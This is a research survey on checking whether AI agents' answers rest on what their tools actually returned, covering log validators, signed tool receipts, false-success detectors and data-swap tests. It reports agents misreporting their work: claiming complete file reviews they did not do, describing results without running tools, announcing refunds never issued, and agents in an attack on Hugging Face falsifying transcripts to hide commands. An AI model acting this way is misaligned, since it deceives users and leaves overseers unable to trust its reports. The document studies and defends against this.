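Agents that operate a computer usually receive screenshots, often along with the text of the page. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had such agents complete psychology experiments in a web browser, then reran four of the tasks without screenshots. The agents still received the page's text and a list of its buttons and other elements. Their scores fell by 31% to 53%, and the drop was statistically significant in three of the four.

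The agents clearly used the screenshots, but we can't tell from a lower score whether they needed them to see the experimental material or just to navigate the page. The size of the drop also depends on what else an agent can use. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that removing screenshots lowered web agents' success, but the drop was smaller in most settings when the agents had tools that reduced their need to browse the page.

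An agent can also act on an outdated screenshot, because the screen can change while the model is still deciding what to do. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent received but is no longer valid when the harness carries it out. For example, an agent may click where a button used to be. As with old stored copies of web pages, this doesn't count as ignoring the new version, because the agent hadn't seen it when it chose the action.

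Taking a new screenshot and starting again can fail if the environment keeps changing. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B had to click on a moving balloon. At 2 pixels per second, its original click succeeded every time, but restarting with a newer screenshot took so long that every click missed. At 4 pixels per second, both approaches failed. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, restarting worked in 99% of trials. A small program that adjusted the click's position took about a millisecond, but it couldn't fix a decision that was out of date.

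An agent can miss that its last action failed even when it has a current screenshot. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a checker that compares the screens before and after each action. The checker first describes what changed, and removing this step lowered the agent's success rate by 6.70%. According to the paper, a model that knows what the action was meant to do may describe the expected change instead of the real one, which is a reason not to base the description on the intended action.

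## What can be checked from the record of a single run?

A run's log can prove that an agent reported a value no tool returned. If the agent's answer matches the tool's output, however, the log can't prove that the answer came from the tool. As the euro example showed, an agent that receives 1.08 and answers 1.08 might have given that answer whatever the tool returned. Ruling this out takes another run with a different observation.

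Even proving that a value in an agent's answer had no source requires a complete log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls for tracking an agent's inputs, steps and outputs, along with what the grader received and decided. An answer can also properly contain values that no tool returned, such as a date from the user's question or an average of several temperatures. A checker that doesn't allow for these will flag agents that did nothing wrong.

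### Matching values to tool outputs

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking logs against formal rules, includes a simple version of this check, which requires every entity in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool output.

Gurram built a stricter validator with four parts:

- **Tools.** The harness must have executed every call the task needs, in the right order where order matters.
- **Parameters.** The executed calls must match the user's request. If the user asked about London but the call that ran was for Manchester, the run fails.
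- **State.** If the task changes something, such as booking an appointment, the changes must be exactly the ones the user asked for.
- **Answer.** The answer must include every required value. Any temperature, price, date or similar value in it must come from the correct observation, the question, or a simple calculation such as a unit conversion.

The validator can identify the correct observation because most of the simulated tools always return the same output for the same parameters. Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls and reproduced every result, apart from the current dates in forecasts. The validator uses no LLM judge or human labels.

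As described earlier, this check scored Gemini-2.0-Flash at 5.6%, while a text heuristic gave it 63.4%. The heuristic compared the start of each answer with a stored reference that only described the task, and a single shared word could be enough to pass. The two methods' rankings of the seven models were also almost unrelated. o3-mini ranked first under the validator and sixth under the heuristic, although it had only 35 runs.

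Human graders given the same references made similar mistakes. Three people labeled 100 runs and agreed closely. The validator could score 85 of these runs and disagreed with the majority label on 18. Gurram compared those 18 with the replayed observations, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the majority label in none. The other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without executing any tool. In four others, the agent had correctly declined an action, such as booking an occupied slot, but the reference assumed that the action had happened.

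This comparison somewhat favors the validator, because the validator also relies on the replayed observations. The comparison can't reveal a mistake in how Gurram interpreted a task, but it shows that people can agree with each other and still be wrong when they can't see what the tools returned.

The checking method also affects experimental results. When Gurram had the harness corrupt one argument in the first call, the error rate measured by the validator rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rate measured by a panel of three LLM judges, which had only the task descriptions for reference, rose from 67.2% to 69.7%. The judges had already marked most of the uncorrupted runs wrong, so they recorded few new errors.

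A validator's accuracy depends on its list of expected calls. The benchmark's original list contradicted the user's question in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram worked out the correct calls from the questions. With the original list, many correct runs would have failed, and the models' average score would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. The method also needs tools that return the same result when rerun, which rules out most live services unless the harness saved their outputs. Because the validator checks values against the whole task, it could miss an agent that swaps the temperatures of two cities.

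### Checking what the agent says it did

Researchers can also use logs to check an agent's claims about its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. One task was to audit the security of a billing service. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had entered the agent's context, so listing the filename was not enough.

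By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge compared each final report with the list of unread files. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). These rates come from five demanding tasks, and the researchers chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

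The log is much stronger evidence that an agent did not read something than that it did. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

### Signed records of tool calls

All these checks assume the log is accurate. Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents had found ways to run a different command from the one the transcript showed.

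In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes that the harness create a signed receipt for every tool call. After running the call, the harness records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as senders or prices. It also records hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The harness then signs the receipt with a key kept secret from the model.

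The model receives the tool's output with the identifier of a signed receipt for the call, and must cite that identifier when it makes a claim based on the output. If the model tells the user that Alice sent five emails, a checker can look up the receipt, verify its signature and find that the search returned three. If no receipt matches the cited identifier, the call never ran.

An ordinary log would allow the same comparison. The signature adds protection against forging or altering the record. In Basu's formula, the signature covers the hashes but not the number of results or the extracted facts, so an auditor who doubts the count or the facts would need the original output.

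Basu tested the method on 1,200 answers with inserted errors and 600 without.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| The answer cites a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| The answer says a search found nothing, but it returned results | 91.3% |
| The answer misstates a fact from the output | 89.1% |
| The answer misstates the number of results | 87.6% |
| The answer presents an inference as a tool's output | 82.3% |
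| The answer cites a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checker also flagged 4% of the answers without errors. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six error types average 87%, and each type has the same number of cases. Real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. Detecting inferences depends partly on the model labeling its own claims honestly, and models supplied the labels only 85% to 92% of the time.

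A valid receipt shows what the harness recorded, but if a tool returns false data, the receipt will still be valid. It also can't show that the agent reasoned well from the output or used it at all. The harness also has to be trustworthy. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing and auditing agents' actions, acknowledges that its signed receipts can't independently prove that the host is honest.

Signature methods also differ in who can check them. Basu's method uses the same secret key to create and verify signatures, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* describes a version of this method for its own agent software, which generates a new key each time the program starts. This works for a program checking its own agent but is a poor fit for an outside auditor. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, uses a public key, which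 lets anyone verify a receipt without being able to create one. The draft's stated concern is that the operator of an ordinary log can change or omit entries without being noticed.

Matching receipts to ordinary prose is harder than matching them to numbers. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses a separate program to sign each tool call and record whether it succeeded. A small text classifier then looks for sentences in which the agent claims to have done something, and the system checks each claim against the successful calls.

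In 60 live runs with two small models, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies. In seven of those 13 false positives, the agent accurately said it had tried something and failed. The other six involved tool names the system didn't recognize. False positives would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where unsupported claims are probably less common than in this test. If one reply in 20 contained such a claim and the system's error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

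### Asking the agent to declare a failure

A harness can also require the agent to report whether it got a usable result. In the remedy by Sethi and colleagues, the model must write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. The instruction lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. This reduced dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

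Two other instructions that told the model to check the tool's output but didn't give it a way to declare failure reduced the dishonest rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. This supports the researchers' view that models need an acceptable alternative to answering. The status line was less effective when the researchers added it to existing frameworks' prompts. The rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents. For CrewAI, which they tested on half of the domains, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

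A simple program can also use the line to detect likely fabrications. More than 99% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left out the line, 45.8% to 49.1% of its replies were fabrications. A harness could therefore hold back any reply without the line and ask the model to try again.

A FAILED line doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is true, since some replies followed it with a false explanation. Every call in this benchmark failed, so these results can't show how often a model would write FAILED after receiving a good result. The status line also offers little protection against an agent ignoring a result, because an agent that receives 1.17 can truthfully write OK and then answer 1.08.

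### Stopping suspicious answers

A runtime monitor checks a run as it happens and can withhold the answer. Gurram tested one that withheld an answer if the run had produced two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that did not appear in any observation. The monitor used fixed rules instead of a language model, so it added only a few millionths of a second to each run.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld answers on 33.5% of 600 tasks. By the text heuristic, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. This looks like a large improvement, but a monitor that withheld answers at random would also reduce the number of wrong ones. If an agent is wrong on a share w of tasks and a monitor withholds a random share a of its answers, the share of tasks with a wrong answer becomes:

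w × (1 − a) = 0.558 × (1 − 0.335) = 0.371

Random withholding would therefore have reduced wrong answers to 37.1%. Only about 4 percentage points of the 23-point drop came from the monitor's ability to pick out wrong answers. The rest came from answering fewer questions, which also loses the user correct answers.

The monitor did even worse when Gurram scored the same experiment with the validator. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent had been wrong on 100 of them in a separate run without the monitor. Withholding 186 answers at random would be expected to catch about 130 wrong ones. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of labels, but the result gives no reason to prefer the monitor to random withholding.

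The heuristic labeled 85% of the answers withheld for repeated errors as wrong, compared with 56% of all answers and only 24% of those withheld for unsupported numbers. The last figure was low partly because that rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as invented values. The rule about repeated errors was useful mainly because the original harness didn't give models a list of the parameters the tools accepted. Once it did, most of the malformed calls disappeared and the rule rarely applied.

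### LLM judges and false claims of success

Developers often use an LLM judge to read a log and decide whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well these judges detect false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

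The main test used logs from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Advani measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best score across five judge models and several prompts was 0.64. Giving a judge the full specification of the task didn't help.

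The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of success. For example, "Your refund has been processed" made a run look complete even if no refund had been issued. The best score came from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, a similar classifier used only the sequence of tool calls. It scored 0.95 at telling false successes from failures the agent had admitted, while the best judge scored 0.54. False successes often had many calls that read data and few that changed anything. The state check in Gurram's validator directly tests whether the claimed change took place.

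Advani also reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The reported figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier's is still clearly higher.

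The classifier is better suited to choosing runs for people to review than to blocking answers automatically, because half of its flags at that rate were false alarms. It also depends on familiar wording, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An agent could also learn to avoid the phrases the classifier looks for.

LLM judges may still be useful. The judges in these results were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. Maxwell gave judges the easier question of whether a list of verified tool calls supported the agent's reply. On the 60 live runs, the published rates imply that a judge with only 12 billion parameters caught all 26 unsupported claims, with 12 false positives. That is slightly better than the specialized system, though the difference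 could be due to chance.

The same kind of preparation could help people reviewing logs. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a long log into a graph that links each of the agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support it. A reviewer can then start from a claim such as "all tests passed" and go straight to the test run, if there was one.

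## How do tests that swap, blank or corrupt observations work?

These tests run the same agent on the same task several times and change only what it observes. In the euro example, a tester would change or remove the rate that `get_fx_rate` returns and check whether the agent's answer changes with it.

Zhang and Li developed an especially thorough version of this method. They gave agents biology questions and had them analyze data files by writing and running code. Zhang and Li then edited the files so that the same analysis would return different observations.

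### Why a single run can't show grounding

Zhang and Li state the problem as a proposition. For any run of an agent on data E, including its calls, observations and answer, there are two possible agents that would both produce exactly that run but would respond differently from each other if E changed. A grader that sees only the original run therefore can't determine whether the answer is grounded.

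The proof constructs the two agents to behave identically whenever the data are E. If a tester edits the data to support a different answer, one agent switches to the new answer and the other keeps the old one. The original run is consistent with either agent because it never included the edited data. From that run, the grader receives the same input for both agents and must give them the same score, although only one follows the evidence.

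The proposition is about what is possible rather than what is likely. If a tool returns a random 12-digit code and the agent repeats it, the agent almost certainly didn't guess it. The problem is serious when the model could plausibly have produced the answer without the data, as with a well-known gene or last year's exchange rate.

In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small systems that store past results and use them to choose an action. The two systems in each pair matched each other's choices when given the original records, and also when given no records. The researchers then moved the records to different positions without altering their contents, which should not have mattered. In five such pairs, one system never changed a choice, while the other changed 54% to 80% of its choices.

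### Question-only baselines and contrast sets

The method predates AI agents and, in Zhang and Li's account, began with tests that withheld part of the input. Studies from 2018 found that models could often judge how two sentences were related after reading only one, or answer questions about a passage they had not seen. These tests, known as partial-input or question-only baselines, show that a model can pass a benchmark without the evidence the benchmark is meant to test.

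A baseline like this gives only an average. The Claude agents in Zhang and Li's study answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. The data may have produced more than 12% of the answers, because an agent that could have guessed an answer may still have worked it out from the data.

Later researchers paired each test item with edited copies. Contrast sets, introduced in 2020, contain copies with small edits that change the correct answer, so a model that relies on a shortcut will tend to get them wrong. Other tests used edits that should make no difference. Zhang and Li applied both kinds of edit to the raw data that agents analyze. They also checked that each edit had the intended effect on the correct answer, which researchers testing scientific agents had often assumed before.

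### Building the edited versions

The procedure has six steps.

1. **Define the supported answer.** The tester chooses a statistic that determines which answer the data support, and fixes this choice before running any agents. If the question asks which type of cell uses a gene most, the statistic could be the gene's average activity in each type.
2. **Make three edited versions.** A null edit leaves the supported answer unchanged, for example by shuffling the order of the cells. A blank removes the evidence, perhaps by deleting the gene. A swap makes the data support another of the available answers, for example by moving the gene's activity to a different type of cell. Zhang and Li call the last two "withdrawal" and "flip".
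3. **Verify each edit.** The tester recalculates the statistic on every edited file and on every copy of the measurements inside it.
4. **Remove clues.** The versions must not differ in anything that could reveal the edit or the original answer.
5. **Run the agent on each version.** Every run starts from scratch in a fresh sandbox, an isolated workspace with no trace of earlier runs. The prompt stays the same.
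6. **Compare the answers.** The tester also repeats the run on the original data, to find out how often the answer changes without any edit.

Zhang and Li started with 193 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. They first narrowed these to the 22 that a single statistic could decide. For four of the 22, the original data did not support the benchmark's answer. In one case the two leading cell types were tied, and in another the relevant gene was missing. An agent could get these four right only by not relying on the data, so Zhang and Li left them out.

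Clues to a swap are hard to remove. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name in a compressed file's header. The data files also contained precomputed summaries of the original measurements. An agent that read a summary would have had good evidence for the old answer, and the test would have wrongly counted it as ignoring the data. Zhang and Li therefore used a single program to rewrite every file, including the originals, without these summaries.

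They also gave each sandbox a random folder name and turned off web access. They checked the logs of all 2,944 runs and found no attempts to reach other files or the benchmark's answers.

### Separating the edit from ordinary variation

An agent can change its answer even when its observations haven't been edited, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on a fixed set of 500 tasks. Across ten identical rounds of each setup, the gap between the best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random word choice. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

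Rerunning an agent on unchanged data shows how often its answer changes by chance. In Zhang and Li's study, the Claude agents gave the same answer in about 98% of these repeats and in about 98% of comparisons between the original and null versions. The null edits therefore had no visible effect, and chance can explain little of what happened after a blank or a swap.

When an agent is less stable, the tester can subtract the ordinary variation. Xu and colleagues do this by running each condition twice:

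T = D(between) − ½ × [D(original) + D(edited)]

D(between) is how often an answer from the original condition differs from one in the edited condition. D(original) and D(edited) are how often two runs in the same condition give different answers. Suppose answers differ in 50% of comparisons between conditions, 10% of comparisons between original runs and 20% of comparisons between edited runs. Then T = 0.50 − ½ × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.35, so the edit accounts for about 35 percentage points of disagreement. If the edit has no effect, T is zero on average.

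Testers should compare the answers, such as a number or a chosen option, rather than the wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models repeat each of 19 tasks ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments scored 0.69. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so a tester who looked for any change in the text would find one almost every time.

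Measuring an effect on a single task takes many repeats. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, edited prompts and collected 30 responses to each version. In one case, a model misdescribed what some code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The wide gap makes sense because, with 30 responses per version, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points.

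### From answers to a score

Zhang and Li call an answer grounded if it responds correctly to all three edits, and they measure each response separately.

Let E be the original data, and let E₀, E_b and E_s be its null, blank and swapped versions. The agent's answer on E is a(E), the correct answer is c, and the answer that the swapped data support is c′. P is the share of paired runs.

- Invariance is how often the answer survives a null edit: I = P[a(E₀) = a(E)].
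- Responsiveness to a blank is how often the agent reacts to the missing evidence: R_b = P[a(E_b) ≠ a(E), or the agent says the data are insufficient].
- Responsiveness to a swap is how often the agent follows the new evidence: R_s = P[a(E_s) = c′].

Evidence-grounded accuracy, G, counts an answer only if it is correct on the original data and the agent also responds properly to both changes:

G = P[a(E) = c, and the agent reacts to the blank, and a(E_s) = c′]

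G does not include invariance, which Zhang and Li report separately. They also report a strict version of G, which requires the agent to say explicitly that the blanked data are insufficient. Under the ordinary version, an agent can pass the blank test by switching to another unsupported answer.

An invented example shows how G differs from ordinary accuracy. Suppose an agent does 20 runs on the original data and gets 19 right. Each of the 19 has a matching run on the blanked data and another on the swapped data, with these results:

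| | Follows the swap | Keeps the original answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts to the blank** | 8 runs (derived from the data) | 3 runs (reacts only to the blank) |
| **Doesn't react to the blank** | 4 runs (chosen by elimination) | 4 runs (recalled) |

The agent's accuracy is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Only the eight runs in the top left meet every condition, so its evidence-grounded accuracy is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

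The names in the table describe patterns of answers, and the reasons for those patterns are inferences. An agent that can rule out every other option will keep its answer after a blank, because a blank removes only the evidence for that answer. It can still change its answer after a swap, which creates evidence for another option. An agent that remembers the answer will tend to keep it in both cases.

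The paired runs are necessary because separate totals for each edit don't show how many runs both reacted to the blank and followed the swap. In the example, 11 of the correct runs reacted to the blank and 12 followed the swap. Based on those totals alone, there could be anywhere from 4 to 11 grounded runs, for a score of 20% to 55%.

### The deleted PECAM1 gene

For example, the earlier question about which gene marks endothelial cells in hamstring tendon had four options: PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. For each gene, Zhang and Li calculated its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference in the original data, so the data supported the benchmark's answer.

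The null edit shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The blank deleted PECAM1 from every copy of the measurements. The swap exchanged the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 had the activity pattern of an endothelial marker.

Six agents produced 16 sets of runs. In all 16, the agent answered PECAM1 on the original data and after the null edit, and still chose it after the gene was deleted.

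- The three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 said that the blanked data could not support an answer, though they still picked PECAM1. They switched to PAX7 after the swap, so they count as grounded.
- Two of the three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra reported partial support after the blank and switched to PAX7 after the swap. This fits choosing by elimination, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells.
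- The remaining 11 runs, including all those of Claude Opus 5.5, kept PECAM1 throughout.

Accuracy on this question was therefore 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was only 19% (3 of 16). After the swap, the benchmark's scoring rule still compared every answer with the original one, so it wrongly gave full marks to the 11 runs that kept PECAM1 and no marks to the five that followed the data.

### How often agents followed the evidence

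The 18 questions came from 13 studies. Zhang and Li ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5 in Biomni, a harness for biomedical research. They ran each agent three times per version, except the Biomni agent, which they ran once.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit kept after the blank | Followed the swap | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
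|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

Across the three Claude Code agents, accuracy was 95% and evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The agents often noticed that evidence was missing, and their average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100. But they said in only 35% of the blank runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

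The swap results are more informative, because the data then clearly supported another option. The Claude agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, which suggests the agents weren't distrusting the data for contradicting established biology, as a good scientist might. They also followed swaps that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, only slightly more often (67%).

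There is only thin evidence that weaker models rely more on data, even though Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after a blank without saying that anything was missing, and under the strict version all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. There were also so few questions that Haiku's true rate of following swaps could be anywhere from 52% to 91%, and Sonnet's from 30% to 74%.

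### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep its original answer because its prior overrides the data, or because it can't analyze the data well enough to see the change. In the experiments with artificial organisms, agents often failed to work out what their results implied. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the questions and data with a meaningless code. The evidence was the same, but the agents could no longer recall what was known about each gene.

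| Claude agents, ten questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the swap | 58% | 93% |
| Credit kept after the blank | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. With the names hidden, they followed nearly every swap. The two GPT agents also followed more swaps, rising from 53% each to 93% and 87%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that prior knowledge competes with the data, because hiding the names removed most of that knowledge and left the measurements unchanged.

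Some doubt remains about the explanation, because hiding the names also removed other cues, such as hints about which genes belong together. And if a strong prior makes an agent ignore a swap, agents should follow fewer swaps on questions they can answer without data. Instead, they followed 62% of swaps when their answer without data had been correct and 57% when it had been wrong.

Hiding the names helped less with blanked observations. When a gene was missing, agents checked the three remaining options, found that none fit, and chose the missing one by elimination. This happens because the question requires a choice, and it has little to do with memory.

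Four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, gave the agents little to recall. The problems have numerical answers and are so hard that the Claude agents rarely passed, so evidence-grounded accuracy was not useful. Zhang and Li instead checked whether an agent's own answer changed as it should when the data changed. In one problem, exchanging two groups of samples should reverse the sign of the result, from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 on the exchanged data. Both answers were too inaccurate to earn credit, but the agent had clearly followed the data.

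The Claude agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of these runs, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). Imprecise analysis seems to have been the agents' main limitation here.

### Do graders reward following the evidence?

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each judge read the question, the benchmark's original answer and a shortened log, and then scored the run. They measured the probability that a judge would score a run that followed the swap above one that didn't, counting ties as half. A good judge would be near 1, and random scoring would give 0.5.

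The judges scored 0.12 and 0.10, so they nearly always preferred the run that ignored the swap. The benchmark's own scoring method had a result of 0.11. The judges may still be able to recognize good analysis, since they had the original answer as a reference and nobody had told them that the data might have changed. But they followed the reference even when the agent's log contradicted it. This shows that giving a judge the log won't correct for a wrong reference answer.

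The figures rose considerably, to 0.83 and 0.73, when Zhang and Li changed the prompt to tell the judges that matching the reference was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. The judges still scored some runs on blanked data too high.

Agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs where they followed a swap, but in only 13% of runs where they kept the original answer. A user who read these reports would often have had a warning when an answer did not rest on the data.

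Zhang and Li also added an option to each question saying that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, so they lost no credit to it there. They chose it in 57% of the runs with blanked data, which lowered the credit they kept from 77% to 31%. With swapped data, which do support an answer, the option lowered that credit only from 30% to 21%.

The forced choice therefore caused much of the blank results, and the 41% would probably have been higher if agents could have declined. The figure also depends on just 18 unusual questions. In six of them, every Claude run kept full credit after the blank, and in two, no run followed the swap. The questions ask about published findings that the models may have learned in training, so the rates could be very different for a company's private records. Nobody has yet checked the LLM judges' scores against those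 of human experts.

### Editing the data or editing one message

Zhang and Li changed the source data, so an agent that repeated its analysis or tried another method would find the same edited evidence. This approach suits testing whether agents follow what they observe, but it takes a lot of work because the tester has to find and change every copy of the data.

The alternative is to intercept a tool's reply and change only the reply. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) does this with ToxicBench, a set of questions about small tables of sales, stock and similar data. For example, a tool correctly finds that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the agent receives a message that names Store A. The table is unchanged, so the agent could discover the error by checking the rows.

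ToxicBench therefore tests whether an agent checks what it is told as much as whether it follows it. An agent that answers Store B may have ignored the message, or it may have read the message, doubted it and checked the table. These two cases can be distinguished only from the log, so Tao and Yin recorded whether the agent made a relevant new call after receiving the false reply.

They also recorded whether the false reply reached the agent. In tests with a GPT model on 118 tasks, it did so in 86% of runs with the LangGraph and AutoGen harnesses, but in only 74% with smolagents. Success rates fell by 32 percentage points with LangGraph, 26 with AutoGen and 39 with smolagents. If the false reply made no difference in runs where it never arrived, the drops in the other runs were about 37, 30 and 53 points. The averages over all runs therefore understate the effect, most of all for smolagents.

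A tester also has to decide whether to change one reply or all of them. When Tao and Yin changed only one, rerunning the agent could produce the right answer because the later replies were accurate. In that case, an improvement after a retry is weak evidence that the agent has become better at checking.

Testing an agent with blank replies as well as corrupted ones can prevent researchers from concluding that it doesn't know an answer when the corrupted reply has misled it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt, tools and loop the same while an agent's searches returned accurate pages, misleading pages or no evidence. The paper scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 65.8 with accurate pages, 2.8 with misleading pages and 52.7 with no evidence. The score with no evidence shows that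 GPT-4o could often answer from memory, so the misleading pages had led it away from what it knew.

Blanking an observation can also be done badly. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues against removing a step from a run because this puts the system in a situation unlike any it normally meets. An agent that makes a call and gets no reply may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Returning a normal-looking reply with no results should reduce this problem, and swapping in a different observation largely avoids it.

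### Rerunning the task or replaying part of it

Zhang and Li started every run from the beginning. This tests the whole process, including which analyses the agent chooses, but it can't show which observation in a long run mattered. To find that out, a tester can return to a point in a recorded run, change one observation and let the agent continue. Some researchers, such as Khanzadeh (2026) in *Project Ariadne*, make similar changes to the agent's reasoning instead.

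Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay to study a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it, reran the rest of the search, and measured changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps.

Deleting about 36% of the documents made the run worse, even though they didn't help a model that read only that document and the question. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document didn't mention a party, but it named the governor, Linda Lingle, which gave the agent the name to search for next. A test that only checked whether a document contained the answer would have missed such documents.

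That percentage may include some ordinary variation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit it, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents aren't fully repeatable even at that setting.

A better control is to replay the run without changing anything. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that can either replace an observation or have the model make the same decision again. In each case, it continues the run many times. The difference between the two sets of outcomes is the effect of the new observation. Shah checked the method for locating decisive steps only on artificial examples with known causes, and it doesn't cover real tools with side effects, where replaying a refund, for instance, could send the money twice.

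*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this control in a benchmark where one model tries to repair another's failed run. The test changes an action instead of an observation, but the calculation is the same. The original agent continues five times after the new action and five times after its original action, and the score is the difference in success rates. Without this subtraction, the repairing model would get credit for runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

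Replay works only if the tester can restore the situation accurately. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action in a simulated office and check that each observation matches the original exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that run commands. The check discards a run at the first mismatch. Instead of repeating actions, the method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) checks that each new call matches the recorded one and returns the recorded result. It starts executing calls for real only at the chosen point.

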